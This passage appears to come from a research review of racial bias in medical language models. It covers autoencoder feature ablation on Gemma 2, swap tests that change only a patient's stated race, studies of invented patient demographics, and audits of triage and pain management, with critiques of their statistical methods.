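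The last column does not measure the change in bias. Suppose the score is 5.1 for the Black version of a note and 4.6 for the white version, a gap of 0.5. If switching off the features lowers the Black version's score to 4.95 and doesn't change the white version's, the Black patient's score changes by 2.9 percent, but the gap shrinks by 30 percent. In the experiment, the gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, about 10 and 17 percent of the original gaps. It did not change in the other three tasks. Switching off race features in five consecutive layers was no more effective.

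Telling the models "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, the instruction over-corrected, making "Yes" more likely for white patients than for Black ones. Ahsan said in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* that asking for unbiased answers helps but does not guarantee them.

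Instructions to avoid bias have failed badly in other experiments. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested a small first-generation Gemma model on imaginary job applications. Their measure of racial bias more than doubled when they told the model not to discriminate, and other wordings made it reject every applicant. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture. An instruction that worked on Gemma 2 may not work when it is reworded or used in a longer prompt.

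In the same article, Ahsan suggests that the autoencoder could alert physicians when race is "informing the output". But in the note-based tasks, switching off any one race feature changed the score by at most about 0.07, while the racial gaps ranged from 0.15 to 0.51. An active race feature shows that the model encodes race, but the answer may depend on race mainly through something other than that feature.

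### Entangled concepts or missed features

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localised in simple tasks but dispersed in real notes, where it is entangled with clinical concepts. The same entanglement limits attempts to remove race from a whole representation.

The paired summaries complicate this explanation. Both versions describe the same illness and differ only in the stated race, so the clinical content alone cannot produce the gap. Race and clinical content could still become entangled inside the model. For example, earlier layers might combine "African-American" with "pregnant" and strengthen a feature for high blood pressure that nobody would label as racial. Switching off the features labelled as racial would leave that feature active.

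The type of answer a task requires may matter more than how realistic the task is. In the vignettes, the researchers counted how often the model described a patient as Black, and steering had shown that the feature helps produce that description. Switching the feature off could therefore reduce the count even if the model's association between race and cocaine stayed the same. In the note-based tasks, race was already in the text and the model only had to answer "Yes" or "No". This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that neurons tied to explicit racial words had the most influence when models had to name a patient's race.

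The autoencoder may also have missed some of the model's information about race. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained new autoencoders for Gemma 2 on medical exam questions and other medical texts. These captured about 15 to 20 percent more of the variation in the model's activations than the general-purpose autoencoders that Ahsan and Wallace used. Much of what the general-purpose autoencoders missed had a simple linear structure, which suggests that they lacked features for it. O'Neill and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. A different starting point might therefore have produced a "Black" feature with a weaker link to gunshot wounds, or several separate features.

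Even if the autoencoder had the right features, the researchers may not have selected them. They chose features based on what activated them, but Arad and colleagues found that features that respond clearly to a concept in the input seldom strongly affect the output. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy, partly because one concept can be split across several similar features.

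The hiring studies make incomplete coverage more plausible. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race without an autoencoder, by calculating the average difference between a model's activations for Black and white people at every layer. They then moved every token's activation along that direction to the midpoint between the two group averages. If the averages were 6 and 2, an activation at 5.5 would move to 4. This reduced racial gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in four models, including a larger Gemma 2, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two.

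Nguyen and Tan got their best results for the older Gemma model by changing 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in its representation, which reduced bias by 37 to 57 percent. If race takes up a similar share of Gemma 2's representations, seven or nine features would cover little of it. But their method sometimes failed when they changed the format of the prompt or stated race explicitly, so a correction developed on résumés might not work on hospital notes.

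Researchers could test these explanations on Ahsan and Wallace's paired notes. At each token, they could split the difference between the activations for the Black and white versions into three parts: features labelled as racial, all other features, and what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They could then replace one part at a time in the Black version with its value from the white version. If replacing the other features closed most of the gap, race would be entangled with concepts such as pregnancy or high blood pressure. If replacing the unreconstructed part did, the autoencoder would have missed the information that mattered.

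## Changing only the stated race in cases given to language models

In a swap test, researchers change only the patient's stated race, as Ahsan and Wallace did in their pairs of notes. The test needs no access to a model's activations, so it works on any model that accepts text, including commercial ones. Early tests of GPT-4 found racial differences in several tasks. Newer results are mixed, and many are hard to interpret because the researchers did not check how often answers change when race stays the same.

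### How a swap test works

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes the basic design in a short formula:

version j of case i = case i + phrase j

Researchers keep the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings in a case fixed and vary a phrase that adds one fact about the patient, such as a lack of insurance. To test race, they can compare "a 38-year-old Black woman" with "a 38-year-old white woman" in the same case.

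A language model can read two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's stated race, whereas nobody can observe how a doctor would have treated the same patient if the patient had been of another race. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* argues that if the model gives the two versions different diagnoses, the demographic change caused the difference. That holds only if the model answers the same version consistently, so researchers have to repeat each version or use many cases.

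### GPT-4 as the first large example

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran two kinds of experiment that later studies copied. In one, GPT-4 invented patients with a given disease, and in the other, it made decisions about patients whose stated race the researchers had changed.

The second experiment used 19 teaching cases in which the possible diagnoses should not depend on race or gender. The researchers ran each case 25 times for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Race significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in six of the 19 cases. In one of these, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 84 percent of Black men and 64 percent of Hispanic and Asian men. For the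 rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea first.

GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, for 34 percent of Black patients and 43 percent of white patients. But the differences did not always disadvantage the same group. In a separate set of cases, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how strongly it agreed that a patient was exaggerating their pain. It gave white men 3.84 and Black men 2.76, the reverse of a common stereotype.

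Repeating a case 25 times gives a good estimate of GPT-4's behaviour on that case, but 19 cases is a small sample. Other studies of GPT-4 found smaller racial differences. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023) found no significant racial difference in the model's diagnostic accuracy, according to the 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*.

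### Newer models inventing patients

Zack and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to describe 1,000 patients with each of 18 diseases. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients it described, 966 were Black. Asking it to consider how common the disease was in each group barely helped, and asking it to avoid bias made it describe too many Black and female patients for every disease.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated this with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used the same 18 diseases and ten wordings of the request, and ran each wording 100 times per model, which gave 36,000 patients. They defined misrepresentation as

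share of the model's patients in a group − published share of US patients in that group

If 60 percent of a model's HIV patients are Black and the published share is 40 percent, the misrepresentation is 20 percentage points. The researchers called anything above 20 points significant.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
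| Range across diseases | not given | −12 to +75 | −21 to +81 |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for some racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which did not specify US patients in its main requests. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have made the problem worse. In a sample of 20 DeepSeek-R1 answers, the model stated that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without using any numbers.

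The direction of the error is less consistent across a wider range of models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven older open models write 140,000 synthetic health records, covering 20 diseases. The table shows the misrepresentation of Black patients, in percentage points, for four of the models:

| Disease | Published Black share | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi-6B | Yi-34B |
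|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 14.7% | +35.0 | +57.1 | −13.6 | +62.5 |
| HIV | 41.7% | +47.2 | +25.9 | −26.9 | +53.9 |
| Syphilis | 38.0% | −31.9 | 0.0 | −35.8 | +39.6 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 25.0% | −16.7 | −23.0 | −24.6 | −5.7 |
| Hepatitis B | 30.4% | −30.4 | −14.9 | −29.3 | −18.2 |

Yi-6B and Yi-34B are two sizes of one model family, but Yi-6B generated too few Black patients for all 20 diseases, by 17 points on average, while Yi-34B generated too many, by 14.9 points on average. Yi-6B left race out of about 22 percent of its records. If Huang and colleagues counted those records in the total, as they did for gender, the omissions would account for roughly 4 of the 17 points.

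Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased, but the Llama 2 results don't fit this well. For both sarcoidosis and pre-eclampsia, the larger version's share of Black patients was closer to the published share than the smaller version's was.

An overall figure also depends on which diseases are included. Yi-34B's median misrepresentation of Black patients is 3 points across all 20 diseases, but 13 points across the 17 that also appear in Docking and colleagues' list. The published racial shares are uncertain too. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that Black and white people make up 58.6 percent of Americans with hepatitis B, which conflicts with the CDC's statement that more than 60 percent of people living with it are Asian. The two sources may be counting different things, such as new cases and lifelong infections.

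### Why a typical patient is not a decision

A model asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis can be badly wrong about who has the disease and still do well at diagnosis, where it is given the patient and has to identify the disease.

Suppose 55 percent of the people with some disease are white, 25 percent are Black and 20 percent belong to other groups. If asked for 1,000 patients, a model that always describes the most common kind of patient will make all of them white. It would overstate the share of white patients by 45 percentage points even if it had learned the real shares exactly. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been writing prototypes like this instead of representative samples.

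GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients show how odd it would be to treat the invented shares as the model's beliefs. If Black people are 13 percent of the population and 96.6 percent of those with the disease, they must be about 190 times as likely as everyone else to have it:

(0.966 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.034 ÷ 0.87) ≈ 190

Sarcoidosis is nearly three times as common in Black adults as in white adults. A doctor who thought it was 190 times as common would hardly ever diagnose it in a white patient. To test whether GPT-4 does the same, researchers would have to give it cases with symptoms of sarcoidosis and change only the patient's stated race.

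Skewed invented patients can still do harm when people use them in place of real ones. Medical students who learn from them may get a narrow idea of who falls ill, and a model trained on synthetic records may learn the exaggerated pattern.

### Emergency cases with many backgrounds

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested decisions on a much larger scale. They gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases, each in 24 versions. One was a control that didn't mention the patient's social background, and the other 23 added a race, an income level, a sexual orientation or some other trait. The models decided whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

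The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the study used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million answers. According to TechTarget, half of the cases were real. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers also compared the models with physicians.

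In the 2024 version, the largest effects concerned housing and sexuality. GPT-4o was 73 percent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was homeless. The effects of race on triage were small. With all nine models combined, Black patients' urgency scores were at most 0.018 higher than the control's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was significant in one Llama model (p = 0.035), but this was one of 207 triage comparisons (nine models and 23 backgrounds), so a few such results could occur by chance.

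Two features of the analysis make small effects hard to judge. The researchers used a statistical test for unrelated groups, although every group consisted of the same 500 cases, and this can hide real differences. They also compared each background with a control that mentioned none, so the control lacks both the race and the extra words in the "Black" version. Comparing the "Black" version with the "white" one would remove most of the difference in wording that is unrelated to race.

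### Are accuracy and stability separate?

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made the same kind of comparison with exam questions. They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, then added a sentence opening that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (six models, 150 questions and six openings), or 20.3 percent.

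| Model | Accuracy | Answer change rate | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% | 18.0% |

The last column comes from another task, in which the model had to make a small clinical change to a case so that a different answer became correct. For example, doubling a patient's weight doubles the right dose of a blood thinner.

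Purkayastha and colleagues conclude that accuracy and demographic stability are separate properties and that developers should report them separately. The two are separate by definition, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every patient. In these six models, however, they were closely correlated, and the more accurate models mostly changed their answers less (r = −0.95). The rewriting task is better evidence that they are separate, because the DeepSeek model did worst on it despite its high accuracy.

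The change rates for individual models average 36 percent, so they must measure something different from the 20.3 percent figure. They might be the share of questions on which at least one opening changed the answer, but that doesn't fit OpenBioLLM, for which one opening alone reportedly changed more than 80 percent of answers.

A more serious problem is that the added words often damaged the question. The program kept the patient's age when it recognised one and otherwise wrote "45-year-old". As a result, one question about double vision introduced a 45-year-old white man and then immediately a 25-year-old woman. MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six openings, but it may have been responding to race, sex, or the nonsensical wording.

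The models also answered with some randomness. The researchers had run each original question ten times, so they could have reported how often the answer changed between runs without an opening. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 20.3 percent is related to the patient's background.

### Comparing race with an irrelevant edit

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much such a baseline can matter. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. It did so 14.1 percent of the time when they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not significant.

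The effect of a swap should be compared with the effect of rewording the question, as well as with reruns of the unchanged question. In tests on triage questions, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style were larger than the variation between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of rewording. Answers also changed more often when the researchers altered more of the text, so they matched each rewording to the number of words changed in the swap.

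They found a similar result for race. When they repeated an experiment with Q-Pain, the set of pain cases that Ahsan and Wallace also used, five comparisons between demographic groups were significant. In four of the five, an irrelevant edit also had a significant effect.

A matching rate of change doesn't prove that a model is fair, though, because the changes may go in different directions. Suppose a model decides whether to treat 100 patients:

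| Edit | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment added | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White changed to Black | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| One sentence reworded | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Rewording the cases and changing the stated race alter almost the same number of answers. But rewording doesn't change the total number of patients treated, while changing the race reduces it by 11. Researchers therefore need to compare the direction of the changes as well as their number.

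Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 38 percent. The model's probabilities were nearly always far from 50 percent, so few answers changed, and counting changed answers would have missed most of the bias.

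Rewording can also alter a medical case more than intended, which makes the baseline too strict. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a narrower control that replaces one name with another associated with the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If that changes as many decisions as changing the patient's gender does, the model may be reacting to particular names.

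### Seventeen models in November 2026

The newest large test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), includes most of these precautions. It covers 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. They include a model from October 2026, but the proprietary models are small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

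For 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe opioids. The researchers either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Jamal Washington or Emily Walsh. They used several names per group so that the effect of one unusual name would not be mistaken for an effect of race. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man in the same case and, where the model allowed it, used the same random seed for both.

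None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. The few differences that remained significant under a milder correction, applied to each model separately, favoured Black patients.

The figure of 1,386 comparisons overstates the evidence somewhat. The design implies that 672 of them used the six new cases, which are too few for this kind of test. The test measures how often a result as extreme would occur if the sign of each case's difference were random. Six signs have 64 possible patterns, so even if all six cases point the same way, the p-value is 2 in 64, or 0.031, which had practically no chance of remaining significant after the correction. The useful evidence therefore comes from the other 714 comparisons, which used the 50 Q-Pain cases.

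The results for opioids are also less precise than those for pain ratings. In the first part of the study, which covered four models and the six new cases, the data could not rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than race did. The white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of answers, depending on the configuration. A hospital that changed models could alter every patient's pain relief without introducing a racial gap.

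Young and Matthews cite an earlier study that used material closer to clinical notes. It gave 40 real cases from MIMIC-IV to GPT-4 and Gemini and found that race did not affect the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

These results concern pain and may not apply to other decisions. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended more invasive treatment and predicted a worse outlook for Black patients than for white patients. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.016 and 0.055 on the study's scales.

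### When a different answer is justified

A change of answer is not always an error. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should be the same in 91 percent of question pairs that differed only in the patient's identity. A difference could be reasonable in some of the other pairs.

Race can be weak evidence about a diagnosis when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a white patient with swollen lymph nodes in the chest has a 5 percent chance of sarcoidosis. If the odds are three times as high for a Black patient with the same finding, that patient's chance is about 14 percent. A model could reasonably rank sarcoidosis higher for the Black patient.

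The justified difference shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. If a biopsy result multiplies both patients' odds by 200, their chances become 91 and 97 percent, and both need the same treatment. A model that still gave them different diagnoses would be relying on race too much. In the Q-Pain cases, the patient's condition already justifies pain relief, so race should make no difference.

Real differences in prevalence do not justify GPT-4's results. If the model had been using them, it should have ranked the correct disease higher for groups in which that disease was more common. Zack and colleagues found that it did not do so consistently.

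### Race that the swap leaves in place

A model can pass a test that changes only the stated race and still respond to race in real notes through other details. Suppose a model lowers its estimate of a patient's pain when the note mentions that the patient attends a Baptist church, which was associated with Black patients in Adam and colleagues' New York notes. The versions labelled "Black" and "white" both mention the church, so the model gives both the same low estimate and passes the test.

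Stated race may also be the cue that models handle most carefully. Young and Matthews point out that developers train models to be cautious about protected traits, so a plain label could prompt a guarded answer. They expected names to reveal a bias that labels hid, but found no such bias. Names are only one cue, however, and they cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers, sometimes in opposite directions. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a paper on emergency triage, cites evidence of bias against people who write in African American English, even when the text never mentions race.

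Researchers could swap these cues one at a time, for example by changing the church in the note, but that would miss a bias that depends on many weak cues together. Comparing the complete notes of Black and white patients would include all the cues. But those patients also differ in their illnesses, so a difference in the model's answers could be medically justified.
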